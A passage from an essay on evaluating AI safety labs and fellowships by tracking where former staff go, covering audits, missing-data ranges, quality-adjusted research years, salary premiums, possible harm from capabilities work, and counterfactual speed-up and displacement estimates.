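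An AI lab could use the same three questions, but it also needs a written definition of "working in AI safety". For example, it might require that at least half of the person's time goes to work intended to reduce harm from AI. The lab should also decide awkward cases in advance, such as whether it counts to make a company's chatbot more reliable or to recruit for a safety team. When a job title did not show whether someone led a research group, Lu and colleagues similarly had a rule for deciding. They counted the person as a leader if he or she appeared to supervise students or postdocs, had published from that post as last author (the usual place for the head of a group in biology), or held a grant as principal investigator. Two people should code each job separately, and the record should include the evidence they used and the date they saw it.

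### Ask an outsider to check a sample

Two coders at the same lab may share hopes for its alumni, so somebody with no stake in the result should check their work. The ABA began auditing law schools' employment data in this way. According to *Law schools flagged for job data* (2016), only five of the first ten schools it examined had adequate files for at least 95 per cent of their graduates. Two schools scored in the mid-50s, and one of the lowest scorers appeared to have created its supporting documents after learning of the audit. A file could fail simply because a document was missing, so a score in the mid-50s doesn't mean that nearly half of the reported jobs were false. The ABA regards deliberate misreporting as rare.

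The outsider should choose which records to check. For the class of 2024, the ABA selected graduates and told schools to upload the file on each one. An outsider checking a lab should draw names at random from its payroll list, search for those people independently, and compare the findings with the lab's records.

A small sample can easily miss errors. If 4 of a lab's 40 records are wrong, a checker who draws 10 at random has a 30 per cent chance of missing all four. Drawing 20 reduces the chance to about 5 per cent. With so few people, checking everyone may be simplest.

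### Clay's dataset of AI safety fellows

Christopher Clay compiled a similar record for fellowships in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*. He built the dataset during a summer research project and analysed 647 profiles by hand, covering alumni and current participants of nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. The post shows no publication date but was online by February 2026.

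Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards. Clay thinks people are less likely to list less competitive fellowships on LinkedIn, so the true figure may be higher. More than one programme could therefore claim credit for the same career for at least a fifth of these people. The separate totals for the nine fellowships add up to 665, presumably because some people attended two of them and were counted twice. Anyone who added up the programmes' own alumni counts would count even more people twice.

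Clay also reports that about 80 per cent of alumni were still working in AI safety. He warns that he produced this figure very quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his subjective judgement to decide what counted. Asked for his definition, he said he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also estimated that 4.5 per cent of fellows, or about 30 people, worked at the companies building the most advanced AI, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. Someone with a broader definition of safety work might have counted some of those 30 in the 80 per cent.

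The larger problem is that Clay started from LinkedIn, so he could only find alumni who mention their fellowship there. He guesses that they are between a third and a half of the total. He found 218 people from MATS, while the programme claimed 446. One commenter suggested that some of the missing people had left AI safety and no longer thought the fellowship worth mentioning, which would make the 80 per cent figure too high, and that others might be senior enough in the field to have removed it, which would make the figure too low. Without a full list of names, there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

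### What missing people do to the results

Suppose 40 people have left the lab that employed Ines. The lab knows that 24 are still in the field and 8 have left the field, but it can't find the other 8. Of the 32 it found, 75 per cent are still in the field. That figure is right for all 40 only if the missing people stayed in the field at the same rate.

Without that assumption, the lab can still give a range. If all 8 missing people have left the field, the share is 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. If all 8 are still in it, the share is 32 out of 40, or 80 per cent. In general, if an organisation has N leavers, knows that K are in the field and can't find U, then

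K ÷ N ≤ share still in the field ≤ (K + U) ÷ N.

The range is U ÷ N wide, so the lab can narrow it only by finding more people. Suppose it asks former colleagues and traces 5 of the missing 8, of whom 1 is in the field and 4 are not. It now has 25 in the field, 12 out of it and 3 missing, which gives a range of 62.5 to 70 per cent. The original 75 per cent was too high, as is common when people who stay in a field are easier to find.

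Lu and colleagues could not determine what 249 of the 2,284 EMBL alumni in their data were doing. They knew of 636 who led academic research groups, so the true share is between 27.8 and 38.7 per cent. It is probably near the bottom of that range, since heads of research groups usually have web pages. Missing people have a proportionally much greater effect on small categories. Only 91 people, or 4 per cent, were known to have jobs unrelated to science, but the share would be 14.9 per cent if all the missing people did too. Women were also more likely than men to be missing, and Lu and colleagues think they may have undercounted women with careers outside academia.

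Clay's 80 per cent gives a much wider range. The true share could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent if he found half of all alumni, or from 27 to 93 per cent if he found a third. The ends of these ranges are extreme cases, and both ranges assume that he correctly classified everyone he found.

An organisation should report the number of former staff it could not trace as a separate figure. In 2017 the American Bar Association (ABA) combined law graduates whose status was unknown with those who were unemployed. Above the Law's *ABA takes giant step backwards on transparency* (2017) objected that the separate figure had shown which schools were bad at collecting data. The ABA's rules for the class of 2023 again have a category for graduates whose status is unknown.

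### Why a list of notable alumni is not data

ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, has a web page called *Alumni outcomes* with testimonials from twelve fellows who took part between 2022 and 2025. One fellow says that ERA "had a big counterfactual impact" on a research project. This may well be true, and it is useful to know what the fellow thinks ERA contributed. But Clay found 84 people with ERA on their profiles, and the twelve accounts can't show what happened to the others. In an earlier post on its former fellows' careers, ERA cautioned that the post was not intended as proof of its impact.

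Adding more names to a list of successful former staff would not solve the problem. People are on the list because they succeeded, so all of them will be successful whether the organisation helped its staff, harmed them or made no difference. The list will also tend to grow as the organisation ages and hires more people, even if its training gets worse.

A list of notable alumni still has some uses. An evaluator can check each name against the payroll record and, if one is missing, ask how that person came to count as an alumnus. The people on the list may also be worth interviewing in detail about what the organisation did for them, as long as the evaluator interviews some randomly chosen leavers too.

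### Consent and privacy

A complete record of leavers contains facts that some would prefer to keep private, such as a layoff, a long period without work or a move out of the field. In Britain and the European Union, data protection law can apply even when the information comes from a public profile. The simplest approach is to tell staff about the record before they leave, explain who will see it, and ask for a personal email address and permission to get in touch. People should be able to see and correct their own entry. Using someone's name in a fundraising document needs separate permission.

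Removing names is often not enough to keep people anonymous. If a lab of fifteen people publishes a table showing that one researcher left in 2023 and is now unemployed, every former colleague will know who it is. Lu and colleagues replaced names with codes but did not release their full dataset, because they could not make it properly anonymous. They also cut the ends off some graphs so that nobody could identify alumni with unusually many publications. A small lab should publish only totals, and combine years or categories until no group is small enough to identify anyone.

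The outside checker does need to see names. ABA staff review graduates' files in-house and keep them confidential, and a lab's checker could sign an agreement to do the same. Clay decides case by case who may see his raw data, and he asks people outside the major AI safety organisations to explain why they want it.

Some leavers will refuse to take part. The lab should respect that and delete the details of their later careers, but still include them in the total number of leavers and count them as unknown. Three refusals among 40 leavers would widen the range by at most 7.5 percentage points. Dropping those three people from the total would make the results look more certain than they are.

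## Put a value on the later work, including work that may do harm

A complete record of leavers shows where people went, but not how much good they did there. To add up the value of an AI model evaluation, a published paper and a new organisation, a funder needs a common unit, and the choice of unit can decide which labs look successful. When MATS advertised its ninth fellowship round, it reported that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, that 10 per cent had co-founded active start-ups in the field, and that its researchers had co-written more than 115 papers with over 5,200 citations. Even if all these figures are accurate, they don't show how good the work was.

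### Five measures and their weaknesses

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How an organisation could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years worked in the field | Whether people stay, and for how long | The quality of their work | Define the field broadly |
| Publications and citations | Public research that others use | Confidential tests, engineering, management, policy advice | Split papers, add co-authors, cite one another |
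| Organisations founded | New teams and employers | Their size, quality and sign | Call early employees founders, drop organisations that closed |
| Expert ratings | Quality, including that of unpublished work | Work the experts have never seen | Choose friendly experts |
| Earnings | What employers will pay for someone's skills | Benefits nobody pays for, and harm to third parties | Steer people towards the best-paid jobs |

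Years are the easiest thing to count, since the record of leavers already contains them, but they can only show an effect on whether people enter the field, stay in it or leave. Ines would have spent three years at the government institute with or without the lab, so the lab gets no credit for her later work if it is measured in years, even though she completed two more evaluations because of the lab.

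MATS's publication figures work out to an average of about 45 citations per paper. That average could come from a few widely read papers and a hundred that hardly anyone reads. It is also unclear how much of this work came after the fellowship. In an earlier survey, MATS gave a single figure for alumni who had published alignment research "during or since" the programme. A lab that combined the two periods in this way would mix its own output with its alumni's later work, and a funder might then count some papers twice.

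A count of new organisations can capture effects that a count of papers or years would miss. Apollo Research tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed a research agenda and found his first colleagues. But he also credits a personal grant, his mentor and the donors who provided the starting capital. The count would also give Apollo the same weight as a start-up with two employees and no results. MATS's figure covers only active start-ups, so it leaves out any that failed and whatever their founders might otherwise have done.

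Of the five methods, only expert ratings can directly assess the quality of unpublished work. But experts disagree about what is valuable. In the comments below *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one participant argued that most current alignment work is useless, and that people in the field do most of their good by helping others understand what is at stake. That person would presumably give a low score to a technical paper that another expert admired. A funder should therefore choose the raters itself, hide the names of former employers where possible, and mix in work by people who never worked at the lab. Rating takes a lot of expert time, so I expect most funders to count years for everybody and ask for ratings of only a random sample.

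### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, tried to combine the quantity and quality of research in a single unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* sets out the method, which CAIS used to compare courses, student groups and stipends. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on research as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

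A person who differs from this standard gets a higher or lower score:

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt, for t from 0 to 60 years.

Here s is a weight for the person's role and a is their ability. The other terms, which can change over a career, are the share of a full year spent on research (h), the relevance of the research (r), productivity compared with the person's peak (p), a discount for work done later (d), and the probability of still working in AI (q). The benefit of a programme is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it.

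In a simple example from CAIS, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each of whom has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do will start research in two years and continue until year 60. They will work on adversarial robustness (r = 1) with the programme, and on something that CAIS considers irrelevant to safety (r = 0) without it. If every other term equals 1, each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

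In the full model, CAIS gave research scientists a weight of 1, professors 10, and engineers and PhD students 0.1. These weights and the other adjustments change the results a lot. CAIS's estimate for $50,000 of undergraduate research stipends began at 28 QARYs. It rose to 130 after CAIS added career probabilities and role weights, and to 900 after it adjusted for ability and relevance. Adjusting for productivity, departures from the field and the discount for later work then brought it down to 17.

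That is 340 QARYs per million dollars, compared with 140 for a student group at a top university, 19 for CAIS's own discontinued summer course and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students. As a benchmark, CAIS estimated that paying one talented scientist $500,000 to spend a year studying trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) would produce 84 QARYs. Readers asked how one year could count as 84. CAIS had assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as average and that trojans were ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 before small reductions for timing and productivity. One reader then reported that the ability settings in the published code all seemed to equal one, and asked where the factor of ten came from.

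A lab can adapt the method by replacing the career probabilities with the jobs its alumni actually took. Suppose an evaluator codes Ines as a research scientist of average ability whose work is as relevant as adversarial robustness. Ignoring the time adjustments, her three years at the institute are worth 3 QARYs. They are worth 0.3 if the evaluator codes her as an engineer instead, and 30 if the evaluator codes her as a scientist but thinks that testing models for a government is ten times as relevant. The evaluator's judgments can therefore change the value of the same record by a factor of 100.

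CAIS found that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's value by a factor of a thousand, and admitted that most of its inputs came from "a short moment of thought" and later adjustment. The method also covers only technical research, so all the work of the Centre for the Governance of AI would score zero. I would treat CAIS's 2023 figures only as a historical record. The formula is still useful, because someone who disputes a result can see which assumption to change. A lab that uses it should publish the unweighted years next to the QARYs.

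### The salary premium at CERN

Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) took a different approach in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, a study of the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. They valued the training of young researchers by how much more those researchers would earn over their careers, and did not try to value what they might go on to discover.

The economists first estimated that about 36,800 early-career researchers would pass through the LHC between 1993 and 2025, roughly 19,400 students and 17,400 postdocs. In 2014 and 2015 they asked 384 current and former students what difference they thought the LHC made to their salary. Ideally they would have compared former LHC students with similar people who had never worked there, but most of the students had arrived too recently. Current and former students gave very similar figures, and those who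 already had jobs elsewhere put the premium at 9.3 per cent on average.

Florio and his co-authors applied this percentage to average American salaries in industry, research centres, universities and other work. They added about 2.5 percentage points because 14 per cent of the former students in the survey had moved into better-paid sectors. The combined premium was 11.8 per cent, which they assumed would last a 40-year career. After discounting future earnings at 3 per cent a year, they valued the training at €5.5 billion, or about €150,000 per person. This was the largest benefit in the study, equal to 41 per cent of the LHC's total cost.

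The study's favourable result depends on that number. Florio and colleagues expected the LHC's benefits to exceed its costs by about €2.9 billion. Without the training benefit, and with everything else unchanged, its costs would exceed its benefits by about €2.6 billion. It would break even at a premium of roughly 5.6 per cent, a little under half of what they assumed.

The true premium may not be that high. *A "LHC Premium" for Early Career Researchers?* (2016) reports that respondents expected between 5 and 12 per cent, which they attributed partly to expertise and partly to the signal that LHC experience sends to employers. As with other credentials, the signal may benefit only the person who has it. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), which assesses a possible successor to the LHC, uses a wider range of 2 to 10 per cent for an average stay of 3.78 years, drawing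 on earlier studies and a survey of about 2,600 people. The successor is a different project, but at 2 per cent the LHC's training benefit would be only about €0.9 billion.

For an alignment lab, a more basic problem with pay is that it can leave out how a job helps or harms the public. Suppose Ines earns $150,000 a year at the government institute, while a former colleague earns $600,000 helping an AI company train more capable models faster. Measured by pay, the colleague's job is worth four times as much. But if Ines finds a dangerous fault before a model's release, most of the people she protects will never know, let alone pay her. Her salary depends on a government budget, while her colleague's depends on what the company expects to earn and isn't reduced for any risk its models create for everyone else.

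The LHC study counted moves into better-paid sectors as a benefit, which is reasonable if a physicist is equally harmless in finance or in a university. But an alignment lab that copied this method would get a better score each time one of its former staff left a safety non-profit for a better-paid job building AI products.

Pay can also fail to reflect enormous benefits. Florio and colleagues note that CERN almost never patents its inventions, citing the World Wide Web as the famous example. If someone left CERN and gave away an invention of similar importance, the salary method would count only any extra pay they received from an employer. Earnings are more useful for comparing people in similar jobs, such as two security engineers at different AI companies, where a higher salary may partly reflect greater skill.

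### One exceptional alumnus can dominate the total

Salaries vary much less than the value of research does. CAIS suggested that it might be reasonable to rate some researchers as hundreds or thousands of times more able than others once their publication records are available, but doubted that anyone could predict this in advance. An average over a small lab's alumni may therefore depend mostly on one person.

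The lab with 40 leavers eventually traced 25 in the field and 12 outside it, and could not find the other 3. Suppose an evaluator gives a score of zero to the 15 who have left the field or can't be found. Of the 25 in the field, 24 have each done work worth 2 quality-weighted researcher-years, and one has founded an important organisation worth 152.

| | All 40 leavers | Without the founder |
|---|---|---|
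| Total | 200 | 48 |
| Average per leaver | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |

The founder accounts for 76 per cent of the total. Leaving that work out would be wrong, since the lab may have been worth funding for this person alone. But a funder deciding whether to support the next 40 hires wants to know how likely they are to include another such person. If each hire independently had a 1 in 40 chance of being equally exceptional, about 36 per cent of labs with 40 leavers would have no such alumnus, 37 per cent would have one, and 26 per cent would have two or more. The labs' averages would be very different even though they were equally good at training people.

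The lab should publish both columns of the table and, if the founder agrees, name them. It should make this a rule before anyone calculates the scores, so that it can't drop an embarrassing alumnus from the total and keep a flattering one. It should spend most of its checking effort on the founder's score, because an error of 10 per cent there matters more than an error of 25 per cent in everyone else's combined.

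### Work that may do harm

We have assumed so far that the founder's organisation does good. If it does as much harm instead, the score is −152 and the lab's total is −104, even with the other alumni included.

This question arises for OpenAI, whose former staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Supporters may say that the founders created a leading AI company that takes safety more seriously than its rivals and employs many safety researchers. Its staff may also become important donors, and one commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expected far more money for AI safety to come from people at Anthropic. Critics may say that the founders added another competitor to a dangerous race and brought powerful AI closer, and may regard Anthropic's safety research as small compensation.

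Another commenter argued that, if we count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as results of building the AI safety field, the field's growth has probably done more harm than good so far. The post's author, who funds this kind of work at Coefficient Giving, disagreed. She thinks that anyone who blames the movement for speeding up these companies should also credit it for the wider effort to prevent catastrophe. In her view, a world without the movement would not have gained much time and would face the same risks less prepared. Someone else thought the net effect might well have been negative, but that this was far from obvious. I find the author's rule of counting both credit and blame more convincing than her conclusion. If OpenAI claims credit for Anthropic's safety research, it has to accept responsibility for Anthropic's part in the race too, but we would still need to work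 out whether the good outweighs the harm.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has a smaller version of the problem. In 2025 several of its former researchers founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI systems and hopes to automate the whole economy. Its founders argue that automation would make people vastly richer. Critics think the founders are speeding up a dangerous technology with expertise they gained at an institute whose donors wanted to make AI safer. Others might have sold AI companies similar training environments anyway, in which case Mechanize has made little difference.

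Most cases involve ordinary jobs rather than famous companies. MATS accepts that there is a "real and important" concern that programmes like its own might encourage people who end up making AI more capable. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone writing on behalf of MATS said that, according to its own career data, alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1, but didn't explain how MATS had classified the jobs. In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 78 per cent of respondents were doing alignment research and 1.4 per cent were working on capabilities, a ratio of about 56 to 1. However, the 1.4 per cent was one person out of 72, and fewer than half of the alumni had replied. Clay's figure of 4.5 per cent in non-safety roles at leading AI companies is another rough guide.

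Whether 8 to 1 is good depends on how much harm one capabilities researcher does. Let h be that harm, measured in the work of safety researchers. For every nine alumni in these jobs, the net value is

8 − h.

The person who gave the ratio thought that a typical new safety researcher might offset about 100 typical capabilities researchers, and that 10 wasn't a crazy estimate. That makes h between 0.01 and 0.1, and the net value very close to 8. Someone who used the same employment data but thought h was 10 would get −2.

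Another commenter defended the low figures with a hypothetical example. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which is reassuring if the ratio is what matters. But the programme also makes the capabilities workforce 5 per cent larger, and if dangerous systems arrive sooner as a result, the extra safety researchers have less time to prepare.

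The formula also assumes that everyone in a safety job helps. One reply pointed out that methods for controlling today's models could speed up AI development but fail to control much more powerful systems. The post's author also mentions non-technical harm from people who misrepresent important ideas to the public, put off potential allies, or gain power and use it badly. She names Sam Bankman-Fried as one of the movement's negatives.

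A lab should report separate subtotals for the work that most evaluators consider beneficial, the work most consider harmful and the work they disagree about. If it publishes only a net figure, a reader can't tell an organisation whose alumni did nothing from one whose alumni did a great deal of good and an equal amount of harm.

### How long the credit should last

Florio and colleagues assumed that an LHC researcher's salary premium lasts for 40 years. For Ines, a similar assumption would greatly increase the lab's credit. The lab adds two evaluations over her first three years at the institute, or two-thirds of an evaluation a year. If this continues for 40 years, the lab can claim about 27 evaluations. If the effect instead shrinks by a fifth every year after the third, the lab can claim fewer than 5.

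I think the effect usually fades, though how quickly depends on what the organisation did. An impressive name on a CV matters most for the next job, and later employers will teach some of the same skills. If the organisation only sped up someone's career, the benefit ends when they would have reached the same point without it. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that knowing people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety sped her up by perhaps six months, though she adds that it also led to a fellowship.

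A change of direction can last much longer. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, nearly took a job in finance. Instead he spent a year on AI safety internships, beginning at the Future of Humanity Institute, and then joined Anthropic. After that, he says, it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in the field. He thinks his research at the institute was fairly useless in itself, but that the year as a whole showed him he had realistic job options. A later employer might have made him a better researcher, but it could hardly claim to have kept him in AI safety.

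Five years is a sensible limit for a main estimate. It matches the last follow-up date in the record of leavers, so the lab has data for the whole period. The lab can show a separate ten-year estimate for people whose careers it probably redirected.

Research may also be worth less the later it is done. CAIS valued research a year from now at 20 per cent less than research today, mainly because early researchers can shape a field while it is small. At that rate, a year of research eight years away is worth about a sixth of a year today (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). In the simple example with ten undergraduates, this discount alone would reduce each 58-year career to the equivalent of 2.9 years. CAIS thought that 30 per cent was also plausible, and that a higher rate would be reasonable if very powerful AI were to arrive sooner. Others think that the most important safety research cannot be done until models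 are more advanced, which would make later work more valuable.

By 2026 people in the field were asking whether new researchers would have useful careers. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, who expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028, guessed that half of those who started serious AI safety work in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Others replied that talented newcomers would use the same systems to improve faster, and that policy and communications work would be less affected. The post's author added that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved, so training them makes sense even if time is short. These are opinions, and nobody in the exchange gave figures for how much research AI was already doing.

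Automation could make a researcher-year more valuable before making it nearly worthless. Suppose AI systems do half the tasks in a research project instantly and for free, and people do the rest. Each researcher can then finish twice as many projects, or five times as many if AI does 80 per cent of the tasks. But once AI can do all of them, another researcher adds nothing to the number of projects. Until then, a lab that teaches people to choose good questions and spot bad results may be giving them skills that stay useful for longer than the ability to write code quickly.

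Nobody knows when AI will take over safety research, so a lab should list the value of its alumni's expected work year by year. A reader who expects this to happen in 2029 can then add up only the figures to the end of 2028.

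## Estimate what would have happened without the organisation

After valuing the alumni's later work, a funder still has to subtract what the same people would have done anyway (A in the formula) and the work that others would have done in the jobs the alumni took (D). Nobody can observe either amount. The alumni and people who knew them before they joined are best placed to estimate A. Later employers are best placed to estimate D because they know who else applied. AI safety programmes often question their alumni, but a 2026 audit of 17 programmes found that none had published anything on who else could have filled the jobs.

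### Ask the alumni, preferably early

A lab that surveyed its former staff would run into the same problems as MATS, which is a fellowship rather than an employer. In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four rounds and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. It reported that 78 per cent of respondents thought a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Ten per cent said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months.

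The 78 per cent can't refer to all 72 respondents, because that would be 56 people and only about 49 had published any alignment research during or since the programme. If it refers to those 49, about 38 people gave one of the two answers, roughly a quarter of everyone who took part in the four rounds. The most common type of publication was a post on the web forum LessWrong, so some of the lost work would have been much smaller than a research paper.

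Combining "possibly" and "probably" also makes the result hard to use. Suppose "possibly" means a 25 per cent chance that the publication would not have happened, and "probably" means 75 per cent. At one publication per person, MATS would have caused about 10 publications if all 38 people had answered "possibly", and about 29 if all had answered "probably".

Some answers were hard to reconcile. Someone who had organised two conferences chose "Probably no version of this would have happened otherwise", but also reported a speed-up of less than six months and one of more than six months. The answer about Timaeus is more useful to a lab because it covers both what would have happened without MATS and when. Its founder guessed that something like Timaeus's research agenda would have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

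Thirty per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. This shows how much they wanted the programme, but is very weak evidence of what they would have done without it. A sceptic could argue that people this keen would have entered alignment research anyway, and that MATS mainly selected them. But an unpaid place would still have come with a mentor, and when MATS asked some alumni in an earlier survey why they would have accepted so little money, they mentioned savings, jobs they could return to, and the free housing and food.

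A survey should also ask about harm, as MATS did, because a lab that asks only how much it helped will get too high an estimate. One respondent to the MATS survey thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another said the programme had slowed their involvement in AI safety.

In 2026, a MATS staff member was still quoting the 2024 figures to critics, but added that an updated impact analysis was under way. An analysis of a newer survey has appeared online, covering 106 of the 123 alumni who replied to MATS in the third quarter of 2025. Of these, 32 credited the programme with increasing their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional contacts and 21 with providing a reference from their mentor.

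The written conclusions don't fully match these numbers. According to the text, contacts and résumés dominate and people mention skills less often, but skills rank first in the table. The text would make more sense if it were based on the combined total for résumés, contacts and references, which is 75 mentions, but that total could count one person three times. The employment figures look unreliable too. The table puts 94 per cent of the 18 respondents from one recent round at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at leading AI companies. Some people could belong in both groups, but probably not nearly everyone.

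The survey analysis comes from *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 with no named author. The set draws on application records and mentors' evaluations, so it probably came from inside MATS, but a funder should ask for the original survey answers before relying on it. Until then, the safest conclusion is that alumni credit the programme with both skills and credentials. The 2024 survey is consistent with this, with 49 per cent mentioning skills and 38 per cent mentioning career capital that employers could recognise.

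All these people answered after they knew how their careers had turned out. MATS used a better method in its winter 2023–24 round. At the start, it asked its 63 fellows what they would most likely be doing if the programme didn't exist. Twenty-four per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 per cent said the same with a mentor, and 21 per cent said a job at a technology company outside alignment. So at least 37 per cent expected to work on alignment anyway, most of them without a mentor.

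The fellows' comments show that the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. One would have joined a rival fellowship called Astra, and would have gone back to doctoral research only "if that didn't exist either". Another named a job at an AI lab but admitted that this might not have been realistic. The question also covered only one winter, while a research organisation needs to know about several years.

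A lab could ask each new employee in their first week to write down what they would be doing if the lab had turned them down, what they would be doing if it had never existed, and how likely they think they would be to be working in the field in five years in each case. The lab should keep the answers unchanged and compare them with what the person says on leaving.

### Ask people who knew them before

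Well-chosen referees can correct some of an alumnus's modesty or gratitude. A doctoral supervisor or previous employer, who knew the person beforehand, is a better choice than a former manager at the lab, who has a stake in the answer and mostly saw the person after training began. Reference letters from before the person joined are especially useful because the outcome was still unknown. But hiring managers told MATS Research that general academic references are of little use, since every professor calls their students brilliant. It is better to ask the referee to name two or three similar people and say what became of them.

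80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, describes in notes to its 2018 review how it sorted career changes into groups worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. The score depended on how likely the change was to have happened anyway and how much more good the person would do as a result. For the most valuable changes, staff interviewed the person and wrote up the case. If the person had moved into AI safety research, staff would also ask a couple of researchers in the field to guess their potential.

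One of the cases shows what to write down. A New Zealand policy adviser had moved to a highly ranked master's degree in security studies in the United States. He thought there was a less than 50 per cent chance that he would have been on this path without 80,000 Hours. Otherwise, he would probably have been taking a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or still working in its government, though with the same long-term aims. A critic can dispute each part of this account. The outside researchers could judge how promising someone was, but they would often know less than that person about the alternatives.

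### Record rival offers and follow people who decline

A job offer from another employer is firmer evidence than anyone's memory. If Ines had an offer from a second alignment lab when she joined the first, we know she could have done similar work without the first lab. The lab should ask about rival offers after she signs her contract, when she no longer has a reason to exaggerate them to negotiate a higher salary. It should note the employer, the type of work and whether the offer was in writing. But many people stop applying once they accept a job, so someone without a rival offer may still have had good prospects.

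People who turn down the lab's offers are also a useful comparison, because they passed the same selection process and then worked somewhere else. At the lab with 40 leavers, between 62.5 and 70 per cent of them are still in the field. If 12 other people declined the lab's offers over the same period, and 8 of them (67 per cent) are in the field today, then working at the lab seems to have made little difference to whether people stayed.

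That doesn't mean its training was useless. Most of the 12 may have gone to other labs that trained them just as well, in which case the comparison is between this lab and the next-best job. They may also have declined because they had unusually good alternatives. To reduce this problem, the lab can compare them with the employees who joined despite holding a rival offer. And with only 12 people, a single extra departure from the field would lower their figure by eight percentage points. (Applicants whom the lab almost hired provide another comparison, but it has to allow for the reasons the lab rejected them.)

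### The speed-up model

Many former staff would have reached the same career eventually, and the organisation got them there sooner. That speed-up is usually worth much less than the whole career.

80,000 Hours used this model for most of its work. In a June 2018 comment on *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018), a post about charities that claim credit for the same results, one of its advisers wrote that they usually assumed a person would have made the same career change anyway, but between six months and four years later. They rarely claimed more than 30 per cent of the impact of a change. These were one adviser's working assumptions, and a lab that employs someone for two years could have a larger or smaller effect.

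Suppose a researcher, Oskar, leaves a lab and spends the next ten years evaluating AI models. He completes two evaluations a year, or 20 in total. Without the lab, he would have started later but worked at the same rate and stopped on the same date. Leaving displacement aside, the lab's contribution depends on how much later he would have started.

| Start without the lab | Evaluations without the lab | Lab's contribution | Share of the 20 |
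|---|---|---|---|
| Six months later | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| One year later | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| Four years later | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Never | 0 | 20 | 100% |

In general, if someone produces v a year over a period of T years and the lab brought their start forward by s years, the contribution is

vT − v(T − s) = vs,

and the lab's share of the total is s ÷ T. A lab that claimed all 20 of Oskar's evaluations because of a one-year speed-up would be exaggerating its contribution tenfold.

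The result changes if Oskar improves with experience. Suppose he completes one evaluation in his first year, two in his second and three in every year after that. He would complete 27 in ten years but only 24 in nine. He completed only one evaluation in the year he gained, but the speed-up adds three because he reaches his best rate a year sooner.

The estimate also depends on when his career ends. If Oskar would have left the field after ten years whenever he started, the delay would make each evaluation arrive a year later without reducing their number. At the 20 per cent yearly discount CAIS used, their value would fall by a fifth. If AI systems take over this kind of research in three years, T is 3 and a one-year speed-up accounts for a third of the evaluations he can still do.

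People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have a good reason to value speed. A member of MATS's staff wrote in 2026 that the programme's main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. The staff member argued that the best applicants would presumably have gone straight into a full-time safety job if they could, because MATS pays less and carries less prestige. This is a reasonable argument that most fellows had no better offer at the time. But some could have got one six months later, and MATS should claim six months of work for those fellows.

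The model's weakest assumption is that everyone would have arrived eventually. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Oskar would never have entered the field, a 50 per cent chance that he would have entered a year later and a 30 per cent chance that he would have entered on the same date. The lab's expected contribution is

(0.2 × 20) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × 0) = 5 evaluations.

Four of the five come from the 20 per cent chance that he would never have entered. A survey with questions only about delay would miss most of the lab's contribution.

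It is better to ask about dates and probabilities than about credit. Another commenter on Joey's post had helped to assess organisations that campaign for policy changes. The commenter at first asked them how much credit they deserved, but didn't know how to interpret answers such as 40 per cent. Asking when the policy would have changed without the organisation worked better, although that question was also very difficult.

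These estimates seem to stay imprecise even with experience. In a later review, 80,000 Hours called its figures for career changes "only very rough estimates" and gave them little weight, because the counterfactuals were hard to assess accurately. A lab should therefore publish a range, such as the results for a six-month and a four-year speed-up.

### Who would have done the job?

In 2018 Habiba Islam, a management consultant who had trained as a barrister, became senior administrator for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and another Oxford institute. According to 80,000 Hours, she would probably not have considered such a job without its influence, and she went on to unblock the institutes' hiring, finances and office move. The account doesn't cover who else the university could have appointed. Given how badly FHI needed administrators, the runner-up might have been much less effective,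 or there might not have been one, and only the people who hired her would know.

As a simple test, a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the job. If either condition fails, the organisation may have moved people around without adding anyone.

The test is slightly too strict, because a rejected runner-up may do useful work somewhere else. We can allow for this by writing displacement as

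D = p × (j − e),

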